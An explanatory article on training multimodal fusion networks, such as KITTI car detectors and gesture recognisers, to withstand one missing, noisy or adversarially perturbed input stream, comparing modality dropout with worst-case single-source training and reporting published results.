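# Training multimodal networks to tolerate one corrupted or adversarial input stream

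## Multimodal networks and attacks on a single input

A multimodal network is a neural network that takes two or more kinds of input, called input streams or modalities, and produces one answer from them. Speech recognisers combine sound with video of the speaker's lips, and self-driving cars combine cameras with sensors that measure distance. Engineers add streams mainly to improve accuracy, but they also hope the network will keep working when one stream fails. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied whether training can make networks tolerate such failures, and how to do it.

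The running example is a car detector from *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), built on KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car driving on ordinary roads. The detector takes three input streams: a colour image from a camera, a sparse depth map made from the points of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), and a second depth map computed from the two views of a stereo camera. It outputs boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

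Each stream $x_i$ first passes through its own branch, or encoder, $g_i$, which turns raw values into features. A fusion network $h$ then combines the features into a prediction:

$$f(x) = h(g_1(x_1), g_2(x_2), g_3(x_3)).$$

Designers can combine streams at different depths. In early fusion, they stack the image and the two depth maps like extra colour channels and run a single network on the stack. In middle fusion, each branch computes features separately, and shared layers then process the combined features. In late fusion, each stream has a complete detector, and a last step merges the boxes, for instance by pairing a lidar box with a camera box when the two overlap enough. Feng, Haase-Schütz and colleagues (2019) surveyed the trade-offs in *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. Early fusion needs little computation but is sensitive to misaligned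 sensors. Late fusion lets engineers swap one sensor without retraining the rest, but it discards intermediate features. They found no conclusive evidence that any stage is best. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) points out an advantage of late fusion for fault tolerance, which is that the system can still run on a single sensor.

Papers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late fusion" for a network that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "early" for much the same operation on image and text. Checking what each network joins is therefore safer than relying on the paper's label.

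### Missing, corrupted and attacked streams

If the lidar loses power, software can detect that no points are arriving and substitute zeros or a marker. The detector then has to rely on the remaining inputs. A corrupted stream is harder to handle because it still delivers values, and nothing flags them as wrong.

Even random corruption of one stream can do a lot of damage. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, Kim and Ghosh (2019) tested a detector that fuses a camera image with an overhead view of the lidar points, adding heavy Gaussian noise to one stream at a time. Average precision, a score out of 100 for detecting cars while avoiding false detections, fell from 76.4 to 47.4 on the easiest cars when the noise was in the more sensitive stream. Delaying a stream can also do damage, even if the measurements are unaltered. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI*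 (2026), an attack called DejaVu, which delayed the lidar by one frame, cut a 3D detector's precision by 88.5%.

A worst-case perturbation is a change chosen to do the most harm within some limit. It can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose part of a network adds up 10,000 inputs with weights of equal size. If every input moves by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 100 times the effect of one change (the square root of 10,000). An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can push every input in the harmful direction, which shifts the sum by 10,000 times the effect of one change. A network that tolerates random noise may therefore fail under a much smaller change that nobody would notice by eye. Worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker, because no other change of the same size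 can lower performance further.

### The single-source attack

Yang, Lin and colleagues define the attack on stream $i$ as

$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce), and $x_{-i}$ is all the other streams, which stay fixed. The attack is the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most while its norm, or size, is at most $\epsilon$, the attack budget. With the maximum norm, $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. For the car detector, the experimenters set it at 16/256 for each of the three streams, about 6% of a pixel's range. Text has no such scale, so in a sentiment task they allowed one word per sentence to be replaced.

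The definition allows the attacker to see the clean streams, because the best $\delta$ depends on their contents, but not to change them. Attackers who can change several streams at once are a separate problem.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. Applied to one stream it repeats the step

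$$x_i^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_i^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x_i} L)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel of the attacked stream. The attack moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the budget. Ten steps are typical, and the one-step version is the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is some evidence, but not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack may exist.

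PGD needs gradients and therefore full access to the network, which is called the white-box setting. A black-box attacker sees at most the network's outputs, but can try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a substitute network and applying it to the target. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best network kept 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under transfer.

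Adaptive attacks matter most for judging defences, and a robustness figure from a fixed, non-adaptive attack deserves little weight. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the stated threat model. If a car detector compares its streams and discards the one that disagrees, an adaptive attacker looks for a change that both hides the car and passes the comparison. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive evaluations.

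Most of these experiments alter the recorded data directly. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) calls such attacks on-signal and contrasts them with physical ones, such as a sticker on a sign or a laser aimed at the lidar. An on-signal attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal data, so these tests measure the network's robustness more than they simulate a likely attack.

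### Adversarial training

The best-known defence trains the network on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, where $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The outer minimization adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the average loss is low even on attacked inputs. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked inputs. Each step needs new attacks because the earlier ones were computed against weights that have since changed.

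In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write the multimodal version with one perturbation per stream, $\delta = \{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_M\}$. Training against single-source attacks restricts $S$ so that only one $\delta_i$ can be nonzero. The choice of $S$ matters because some streams are more fragile than others. When the researchers ran PGD on the features of one stream at a time with the same relative budget, accuracy fell at clearly different rates depending on the stream.

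Yang, Lin and colleagues gave two reasons to look for an alternative to this method. It tends to lower accuracy on clean data, and ten-step PGD adds ten forward and backward passes to every update of what may be a very large network. One-step variants need much less computation but are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network comes to resist the one-step attack while a multi-step attack still defeats it.

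### Why people expected fusion to be robust

Part of the expectation comes from engineering, where independent sensors rarely fail together. Darkness blinds a camera but does not affect a lidar, and a sticker can change an object's colour without changing its shape. This argument holds only to the extent that the sensors are independent. In the running example they are not entirely independent, because the stereo depth map is computed from camera images, and dirt on a shared lens would corrupt both streams.

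The other part comes from information theory. Mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about an answer $Y$. Kim and Ghosh cite the elementary fact that

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_n) \ge I(Y; X_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Extra inputs cannot reduce the information available about the answer. They can add complementary information, such as colour, which only the camera records, and redundant information, such as the presence of a solid object, which appears in the image and both depth maps. The redundant information should let the network compensate when one input is faulty.

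*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) set out to challenge the security argument for fusion, which is that as long as one source is not attacked, some possible fusion algorithm could rely on that source. Many people went further and treated fusion itself as a defence. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that 16 proposed sensor fusion as a protection, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

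For the car detector, any two of the three input streams carry enough information to detect cars almost as well as all three. Yang, Lin and colleagues showed this by training comparison detectors, which they call oracles, without the attacked stream. On cars of medium difficulty, a standard detector with three clean streams scored 93.5. The oracle without the camera image scored 90.4, and those without one of the two depth maps scored above 92. Yet the accuracy of ordinary three-stream detectors collapses when an attack hits any one stream.

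### What clean training data leave open

The inequality is about the information in the inputs, so it holds even when one of them is corrupt. A damaged image plus two good depth maps is never less informative than the two depth maps alone, because the image can be ignored. But a network has to ignore the corrupt input at the right moment, without being told which one is corrupt. Only the oracle is given that information, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to do without it.

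If three input streams each give an estimate of 20 metres for the distance to the car ahead, a fusion rule that averages the estimates and one that takes their median both output 20. If a fault changes one estimate to 80, the average rises to 40 while the median stays at 20. The two rules have exactly the same loss on clean data, so training on clean data cannot favour the median, which is the safe rule.

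Kim and Ghosh use a linear model in which two streams each carry some private information and a common component $z_3$, which enters the true answer with weight $\beta_3$. The model gives $z_3$ the weight $g_1$ through the first stream and $g_2$ through the second. Every split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ fits clean data perfectly. If $\beta_3$ is 10, the weights can be 5 and 5, 1 and 9, or 20 and −10, but a unit error in the second stream's copy of $z_3$ shifts the three predictions by 5, 9 and 10 in size. The standard least-squares solution happens to be the even split, but that is a property of the solver in a linear problem, and the even split halves the damage without removing it.

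Deep multimodal networks often rely much more on one input stream than another. Wu and colleagues proposed in *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) that joint training comes to rely on whichever stream is fastest to learn from. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) illustrates the mechanism with a small example in which two streams each offer three useful features. Branches trained separately learn all six, but a jointly trained network learns only three, because three are enough to bring the training loss to zero and no error then remains to drive further learning. The network would have needed the other three as a reserve if one stream were corrupted.

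This imbalance has a measurable consequence for attacks. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, studied networks that join the features of two streams and apply a linear classifier. They proved that an attack on stream 1 alone must have a size of at least

$$\frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{c_1\tau_1}$$

to change the answer. The margin $\zeta_i$ is the distance between a stream's features and the boundary with the nearest wrong class, $c_i$ is the weight of that margin in the final decision, $\tau_i$ is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with the input, and $\beta$ is a constant. For an attack on stream 2 only the denominator changes, to $c_2\tau_2$. Heavy reliance on a fragile stream makes $c_1\tau_1$ large and the guaranteed radius small, while neglect of the other stream keeps its margin, and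 so the numerator, low. The bound guarantees only a minimum, but it fits their experiments on video clips with sound, where attacks on the audio did more damage than attacks on the picture. Zhou and colleagues found a similar lopsidedness in five camera-radar systems in 2026. Blurring or distorting the camera image badly degraded performance, whereas the radar perturbations they tried had smaller effects, and they attribute this partly to the systems' strong dependence on camera features.

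Researchers disagree about how to protect these networks. The simplest proposal is to remove whole streams at random during training, so that the network learns to answer from the rest. A stricter one is to train on whichever single corrupted stream currently does the most damage. Some researchers would harden each branch by adversarial training. Others leave the branches alone and train the fusion step to find and exclude the stream that disagrees with the rest, or try to repair that stream from the clean ones. Sceptics doubt that added streams give real robustness under any of these schemes. Zhang and colleagues point out that more streams give an attacker more inputs to attack, and Cao and colleagues built a single object that deceived camera and lidar together. On this view, extra inputs make an attack harder but may not prevent it.

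## The case for training with inputs removed

Modality dropout prepares a network for a lost input by removing whole streams at random during training. For each training example, the program draws a mask $m = (m_1, m_2, m_3)$, in which $m_i = 1$ keeps stream $i$ and $m_i = 0$ drops it. If the mask drops every stream, the program draws again, because a detector with no input can only guess. It then replaces the dropped streams with zeros or a marker, runs the detector on the rest, and updates the weights with the usual loss and the usual correct boxes. Over many steps, training minimizes

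$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_m\big[L\big(f(m_1x_1,\; m_2x_2,\; m_3x_3),\; y\big)\big].$$

Removing inputs during training exposes the network to every combination of working sensors, so a failed lidar is no longer unfamiliar. Unlike adversarial training, this method adds almost no computation. It works with any fusion design and doesn't require a model of how a sensor might fail.

### ModDrop

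An early statement of the method is *ModDrop* (2015), in which Neverova, Wolf and colleagues trained a network to recognise 20 Italian conversational gestures from video of each hand, body pose and sound. They built on earlier deep networks for audio-visual speech, including work by Ngiam and others on classifying spoken letters and digits.

They first trained each branch to classify gestures alone. Next they joined the branches through shared layers, initialized to average the branches' predictions, with no connections between streams. Finally they allowed connections between streams and trained the whole network while randomly dropping streams. Ideally, they would have minimized the sum of the losses over all $2^K$ subsets of $K$ streams. Because that sum takes a lot of computation, they sampled one subset at a time, dropping each stream independently with a probability of 10%.

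The comparison network had the same design and the same ordinary dropout, which zeroes 20% of individual input values, but was never trained with a whole stream removed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test condition | Without ModDrop | With ModDrop |
|---|---|---|
| All streams present | 96.77 | 96.81 |
| Body pose missing | 38.41 | 92.82 |
| Sound missing | 84.10 | 92.59 |
| Video of both hands missing | 53.13 | 73.28 |
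| Body pose with 50% pepper noise | 93.31 | 94.28 |
| Sound with 50% pepper noise | 94.76 | 94.96 |

When body pose was missing, ModDrop recovered 54 points without reducing clean accuracy. The result was weaker when the hands were missing, probably because some gestures share a body pose and differ only in hand shape. No training method can recover information that only the missing stream carries.

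The gains under noise were about a point or less. Pepper noise blacks out scattered values, so it resembles partial removal more than misinformation, and the comparison network already performed fairly well under it. Neverova and colleagues saw the same pattern when they cut images of handwritten digits into quarters and treated each quarter as a stream. The error rate fell from 10.74% to 2.30% with one quarter covered, but only from 1.74% to 1.56% with one quarter noisy.

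Robotics researchers soon took up the idea. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) proposed Sensor Dropout, a version for networks that steer a vehicle directly from its sensors. They added a second loss term to make the steering less jerky when a sensor suddenly fails.

### Why removal strengthens each branch

Joint training improves a branch only to the extent that the branch improves the combined answer. Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, measured the effect on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of kitchen videos with sound. They trained networks to recognise eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, and tested them in a kitchen absent from the training data. A video network trained alone scored 59.46%, while the video branch of a jointly trained network scored 56.53% when tested alone. An audio network trained alone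 scored 44.17%, and the joint network's audio branch scored 42.32%. With both streams, the joint network scored 59.09%, slightly below the video network trained alone.

They attribute this to coincidences between streams. In a quiet kitchen, the sound of chopping coincides with the visible movement of the knife, and the branches learn features that are useful only in combination. Modality dropout counters this dependence by removing a stream from some training examples. When the sound is missing, features that need it produce errors, so the video branch has to learn features that work alone.

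The linear model from Kim and Ghosh shows the effect in numbers. Clean data could not decide between splitting a total weight of 10 as 5 and 5, 1 and 9, or 20 and −10. Now suppose that each stream drops out independently with probability $q$, and that the program scales up the surviving streams by $1/(1-q)$ to keep the average input unchanged. For a component with unit variance, the expected squared error is

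$$(10 - g_1 - g_2)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\,(g_1^2 + g_2^2).$$

The first term is the clean error, which is zero for all three splits. The sum of squares in the second term is 50 for the even split, 82 for 1 and 9, and 500 for 20 and −10. Dropout therefore favours spreading the weight evenly. Neverova and colleagues derived a related result for a layer of sigmoid units, where dropping streams adds a term made only of products between different streams. This term pushes the weights of correlated inputs to agree and tends to vanish when the streams are independent.

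### Drop rates, markers and clean accuracy

With a 10% drop rate, the car detector would lose one stream in 24% of training examples and two in about 3%. With a 50% rate, it would receive all three streams in only one example in seven. High rates train the network more on missing inputs but less on the complete input, where it can learn to combine complementary information.

In the linear formula, removing inputs during training also makes predictions from clean data too small. At $q = 0.1$ the best weights are about 4.7 each, and the prediction is about 5% too small. At $q = 0.5$ they are 3.3 each, and the prediction is a third too small. A deep network can avoid much of this loss if it can tell which streams are missing, because it can then respond differently to complete and incomplete inputs. That may be why ModDrop did not reduce performance on clean gestures, although its low drop rate,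 which the experimenters tuned on validation data, must also have helped. A designer can also set a different rate for each stream and remove the dominant one more often.

The choice of replacement affects how clearly the network can recognize a missing stream. If engineers have normalized a stream to a mean of zero, zeros represent an average input, which is a fairly neutral substitute. In a depth map, however, zero may also be a legitimate value. A learned marker, or a separate mask that records which values are real, removes the ambiguity. Zeros at the input of a branch can still produce nonzero features, whereas setting the branch's output to zero removes that branch's contribution completely.

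Dropping individual features is a poor substitute for dropping streams. If 20% of the body-pose values vanish, the other 80% still describe the pose, so the network never trains without pose information. The comparison network in the ModDrop experiment was trained this way and still fell to 38.41% without body pose. Yarici and AlRegib likewise found that ordinary dropout within each branch raised accuracy in unseen kitchens only from 59.09% to 59.45%.

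### Alternatives to random removal

Three methods from 2026 have the same goal but use other means. One of them, MER-DG, never removes a stream. It adds one penalty when a feature varies too little across a batch of examples and another when features within a branch are strongly correlated. Both penalties keep a branch from discarding features that the other stream makes unnecessary. When Yarici and AlRegib silenced the audio branch, the ordinary joint network fell 10.94 points, from 59.09% to 48.15%. With MER-DG, it fell 8.55 points, from 62.82% to 54.27%. Silencing the video lowered the score by 20.62 points without MER-DG and 19.64 with it.

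These reductions in the damage are modest, and part of the final advantage comes from higher accuracy on complete inputs. The oracle, a network trained on video alone, is a stricter comparison. It scored 59.46%, 11 points more than the ordinary joint network scored without sound, and MER-DG closed about half of that gap.

In *ModalImmune*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that random removal is undirected. Their controller estimates how much each stream contributes by comparing the loss with and without it, then concentrates on the streams with the largest effect. The method collapses the chosen stream's features by pulling them towards random noise and penalizing variety among them. A further check freezes or limits updates to that branch if they threaten to destabilize training. Fu and colleagues report better resilience to both removal and corruption, and describe the result as immunity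 to a destructive stream. But in the training loss for these steps, the fusion network receives only the other streams, so it practises working without an influential stream but never has to resist a misleading one.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, spread out the features within each stream and pull matching features from different streams together only when they are further apart than a set tolerance. One test, directly relevant to the difference between missing and corrupted inputs, used recordings of 55 human activities from radar, Wi-Fi and RFID (radio tags). RFID was the weakest stream. In one baseline system, radar and Wi-Fi together scored 89.92%, and adding clean RFID raised this only to 90.09%.

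When the experimenters degraded RFID at test time, they found that partly corrupted readings could do more harm than no readings. They suggest that misleading signals interfere with fusion. The corruption was random, and the system could have ignored RFID with little loss in performance. Tolerating a missing stream is therefore a separate property from tolerating a corrupted one, even without an attacker.

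### From missing streams to attacked streams

Modality dropout teaches a network to answer without the camera when the camera is visibly absent. It is plausible that this also protects against attacks, since an attack on the camera should not matter much if the network can answer without it. But an attacked camera is not visibly absent. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026), for instance, disabled one of a flying robot's cameras during simulated flights by deleting its depth readings and setting the matching part of a mask to zero. The mask identified exactly which readings the control network had to do without. An attacked camera keeps delivering a full image, and its mask still marks every pixel as valid.

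Training with inputs removed does not determine how a network handles a false input. If training randomly removes one or two of the three distance estimates of 20 metres, averaging the rest still gives 20, and so does taking their median. Neither rule makes an error on any training example, so modality dropout cannot favour the median any more than clean data could. The network needs only one correct estimate when the others are missing, but it needs two to outvote a false one.

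Another problem is that a flexible network can recognise when streams are missing, so it can learn to process incomplete inputs one way and complete inputs another. An attacked input looks complete, so the network processes it as a complete input, and may still rely heavily on a single stream. Shared weights will carry over some of the benefit of training with inputs removed, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

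The bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues suggests that modality dropout should enlarge the radius within which an attack on the dominant stream is guaranteed to fail, because it should widen the margin of a neglected branch and spread the weights more evenly. However, it does not train the network to reduce $\tau$, the sensitivity of a stream's margin to small changes in the input. If a tiny change to the image can greatly change the camera branch's features, halving the weight on that branch only doubles the size of the change that the attacker needs.

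Few experiments appear to have run PGD against a network trained with modality dropout, so whether this training protects against adversarial attacks remains largely untested. Neverova and colleagues, Yarici and AlRegib, and Xia and colleagues all tested removal and random corruption, but none of them ran PGD.

The closest evidence comes from methods that, like modality dropout, aim to strengthen each branch. Yang, Wei and colleagues trained networks on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips of actions with characteristic sounds, and then either removed the audio or attacked it with PGD. They did not test modality dropout itself, and the most similar method they tested was gradient blending, which adds separate training on each stream. Their own method, CRMT, widens the margin of the weaker branch and then adjusts the streams' weights to enlarge the guaranteed radius. The table gives accuracy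 in percent.

| Training method | Clean | Audio missing | Audio under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 |
| Gradient blending | 70.4 | 43.0 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 |

Gradient blending gained 20 points over ordinary training when the audio was missing, but fewer than 5 when it was attacked. Adversarial training gained 3 points when the audio was missing and 26 when it was attacked. Tolerance of a missing stream is therefore a poor predictor of tolerance of an attacked one.

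CRMT is the best evidence for the optimistic view, since it gained substantially in both tests without training on attacked inputs. However, besides strengthening the branches, it also sets the weights to resist attacks. Its accuracy was still 26 points lower with attacked audio than with no audio, and it had no way to detect when it should ignore the audio.

Modality dropout can help defend against an attack once another mechanism has identified the attacked stream. The system can then replace that stream with zeros, which turns the attack into an ordinary missing input. In the gesture experiment, a network trained with ModDrop would then score 92.82% after losing body pose, compared with 38.41% for a network trained without it. The simplest way to extend training beyond missing inputs is to leave the damaged stream in place, starting with random noise on one stream at a time.

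## The case for training on the worst single corrupted input

Kim and Ghosh propose training the network on the fault it will face in use, where one stream is corrupted, the others are intact, and nothing identifies the corrupted one. Their method corrupts each stream separately, measures the loss each time, and updates the network on whichever corruption raised the loss most.

A network can learn things from corrupted examples that it cannot learn from clean examples or removed streams. In the earlier example of three distance estimates, training with one false estimate favours the median over the average, because only the average is then wrong. Training on clean data or with missing estimates gives no reason to prefer the median.

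### Many error-free solutions

Kim and Ghosh derive their method from the linear model described earlier, in which two streams share the component $z_3$. In full, the answer is

$$y = \beta_1^T z_1 + \beta_2^T z_2 + \beta_3^T z_3.$$

Stream 1 contains $z_1$ and $z_3$, and stream 2 contains $z_2$ and $z_3$. The model stacks the two streams, so it has separate weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two copies of $z_3$. Any split with $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$ gives no error on clean data.

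Now suppose independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ corrupts every component of one stream. The other stream's copy of $z_3$ stays clean, just as dirt on a camera lens doesn't affect the lidar. The expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\|\beta_1\|^2 + \|g_1\|^2)$ when stream 1 is noisy and $\sigma^2(\|\beta_2\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2)$ when stream 2 is. Changing the private weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ would cause errors on clean data, so the model can change only how it splits the shared weight between the streams.

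In this example, the squared weights are 1 and 2 for the private components and 4 for the shared one, so $\beta_3 = 2$, and the noise variance is 1. Every split in the table is perfect on clean data.

| Shared weights $g_1$, $g_2$ | Loss with stream 1 noisy | Loss with stream 2 noisy | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −4 | 37 | 18 | 37 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25, 0.75 | 2.5625 | 2.5625 | 2.5625 |

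### The MaxSSN loss

Kim and Ghosh call their training objective MaxSSN, for maximum single-source noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxSSN}} = \max_i \; L\big(y,\, f(x_i + \epsilon_i,\; x_{-i})\big).$$

It is the largest loss over the streams when noise $\epsilon_i$ corrupts one of them at a time. For the linear model they found the split that minimizes it while keeping the clean error at zero. Writing $b_i$ for $\|\beta_i\|^2$, the best weights when $|b_2 - b_1| < b_3$ are

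$$g_1 = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \frac{b_2 - b_1}{b_3}\Big)\beta_3, \qquad g_2 = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \frac{b_2 - b_1}{b_3}\Big)\beta_3,$$

and the worst loss is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{b_1 + b_2}{2} + \frac{b_3}{4} + \frac{(b_2 - b_1)^2}{4b_3}\Big).$$

This solution shifts shared weight towards the stream with less private weight until a fault in either stream would do the same damage. In the example, stream 1 gets 0.625 of the shared weight and stream 2 gets 0.375, which gives the last row of the table.

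If $b_2$ is at least $b_1 + b_3$, no split can bring both losses below $\sigma^2 b_2$, and the model does best by taking all the shared information from stream 1. For example, with squared weights of 1, 6 and 4, noise in stream 2 always causes a loss of at least $6\sigma^2$, because the answer depends so heavily on information that only stream 2 carries. The same holds with the streams swapped if $b_1$ is at least $b_2 + b_3$.

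### Why noise on all streams gives a different answer

A more familiar way to train for robustness is to treat all the streams as one large input and add noise to everything. In the linear model, the loss is then

$$\sigma^2\big(b_1 + b_2 + \|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2\big).$$

The private weights are constants in this sum, so they do not affect where its minimum lies, and the even split is always best. In the example, the even split has a total loss of 5 and the MaxSSN solution has 5.125. Training with noise on both streams therefore produces the even split, although its loss under the worst single fault is 3, compared with 2.5625 for the MaxSSN solution. Kim and Ghosh proved that, for unit noise, the two solutions' worst single-fault losses differ by at least a quarter of $|b_2 - b_1|$, or a quarter of $b_3$ when one private component dominates.

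Corrupting one stream at a time changes the solution only if training minimizes the maximum of the two single-stream losses. Their average is exactly half the loss above, so minimizing it gives the same solution and leaves the problem unsolved.

Training on the maximum has a modest advantage here. Moving from a split of 0 and 2 to the even split halves the worst loss, and training on the maximum then removes another 15%. With equal private weights, it removes nothing. A linear model also has fixed weights, so it can spread its reliance across streams but cannot ignore one that becomes noisy. A deep network might learn to do so, so the linear result motivates experiments on deep networks more than it predicts their outcome.

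### TrainSSN and TrainSSNAlt

In a deep network nobody knows which weights carry shared information, so a trainer cannot adjust those weights and hold the clean error at zero. Kim and Ghosh alternate between clean and corrupted updates instead. With a camera and a lidar, a corrupted update in their main algorithm, TrainSSN, has three steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and make two versions, one with noise in the image and one with noise in the lidar points.
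2. Run the network on both versions and compare the losses.
3. Return to the version with the larger loss, compute its gradient, and update the weights.

The next update uses a clean batch. For $n$ streams, a corrupted update takes $n + 1$ forward passes and one backward pass. The trainer could instead store a gradient for every version and keep the one with the largest loss, but this would need $n$ backward passes and much more memory.

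TrainSSNAlt is a faster variant that skips the comparison. It alternates clean and corrupted updates, adding noise to the image in one corrupted update, to the lidar in the next, and so on. In the linear model this minimizes the average loss, so it would find the even split. The experimenters compared both algorithms with TrainASN, which adds noise to all streams at once.

### The latent ensemble layer

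Kim and Ghosh also changed the fusion step. They tested on AVOD, an openly available detector whose camera and lidar branches each produce a stack of channels. Each channel maps where a particular learned feature appears. AVOD normally fuses the two stacks with an element-wise mean, which averages the first camera channel with the first lidar channel, the second with the second, and so on, so noise in the image enters every fused channel.

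The latent ensemble layer first stacks the channels $[z]_k$ of all the streams. It then computes each output channel as a weighted sum of them,

$$[\hat z]_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k w_k^{(j)} [z]_k\Big),$$

where $\phi$ sets negative values to zero. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero, so each output channel tends to draw on only a few inputs. One output might combine a camera channel with two lidar channels, while another uses lidar alone and stays clean when the image is noisy. The weights do not change after training, so the layer limits how far noise spreads without having to find out where it came from.

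### Tests on KITTI

The researchers trained AVOD on 3,712 KITTI frames and tested it on 3,769 others. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of about 191 for pixel values (0 to 255) and 0.15 for lidar coordinates. The table gives average precision for detecting cars in 3D, and "worst" is the lower of the two scores with one noisy stream.

| Fusion | Training | Easy, clean | Easy, worst | Moderate, clean | Moderate, worst |
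|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Clean data | 76.41 | 47.41 | 72.74 | 41.84 |
| Mean | TrainASN | 75.96 | 61.53 | 66.68 | 52.72 |
| Mean | TrainSSN | 76.28 | 71.65 | 67.10 | 62.14 |
| Mean | TrainSSNAlt | 77.46 | 71.66 | 67.61 | 57.61 |
| New layer | Clean data | 77.79 | 61.97 | 67.69 | 53.95 |
| New layer | TrainASN | 75.00 | 74.24 | 64.75 | 58.25 |
| New layer | TrainSSN | 74.25 | 68.16 | 65.00 | 60.39 |
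| New layer | TrainSSNAlt | 76.04 | 68.63 | 66.42 | 55.48 |

With mean fusion, TrainSSN recovered 24 of the 29 points lost to noise on easy cars. It also reduced the difference between the scores for the two noisy streams from 26.70 points to 3.71, which is the balance the training loss is designed to produce. The new layer alone, without noisy training data, raised the worst score from 47.41 to 61.97.

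On clean inputs, TrainSSN barely lowered precision for easy cars but lowered it by 5.6 points for cars of moderate difficulty. For locating moderate cars on an overhead map, precision fell from 86.49 to 79.60, a drop that Kim and Ghosh call small. TrainSSNAlt avoided this drop on the map but not in 3D.

Training on the maximum loss (TrainSSN) did not consistently beat simple alternation (TrainSSNAlt). With mean fusion, the two tied on easy cars, but TrainSSN led by 4.5 points on moderate ones. Kim and Ghosh suggest that alternation may be enough when there are only two streams, and that a deep network can adjust its features as well as its fusion weights. When they froze the feature extractors and retrained only the later layers, TrainSSN with mean fusion reached 62.46 on noisy easy cars instead of 71.65.

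The new layer and the new loss did not give additive gains when used together. With the new layer, TrainASN was best on noisy easy cars, and TrainSSN scored lower than it had with mean fusion. Kim and Ghosh also tried joining the features by concatenation, the deep counterpart of stacking in the linear model, and retraining only the later layers. TrainASN again beat TrainSSN on noisy easy cars, by 68.21 to 64.39, contrary to what the linear analysis would suggest. They argue that concatenation mixes many channels without any sparsity, so training may need stronger guidance.

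The clearest result in favour of the maximum came from tests with a more realistic fault, in which either the lidar kept only 16 of its 64 laser lines or the image had three of every four rows blacked out. With the new layer, TrainSSN raised the worst score on easy cars to 73.33, from 61.70 after clean training, compared with 64.77 for TrainSSNAlt and 65.74 for TrainASN.

These results date from 2019 and cover one detector with two streams. The networks were tested on the same type of corruption they trained on, so the tests do not show how they would handle an unfamiliar fault. The experimenters repeated each noisy evaluation five times with new noise, but this doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if they retrained the networks, so differences of a few points may be partly chance.

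Later work supports the broader claim that the fusion step matters, but the best design is less clear. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compares fusion methods in a camera-lidar detector under motion blur and reduced lidar beams. It finds attention and averaging the most stable, but averaging was the weak baseline in Kim and Ghosh's tests.

### Later worst-case losses

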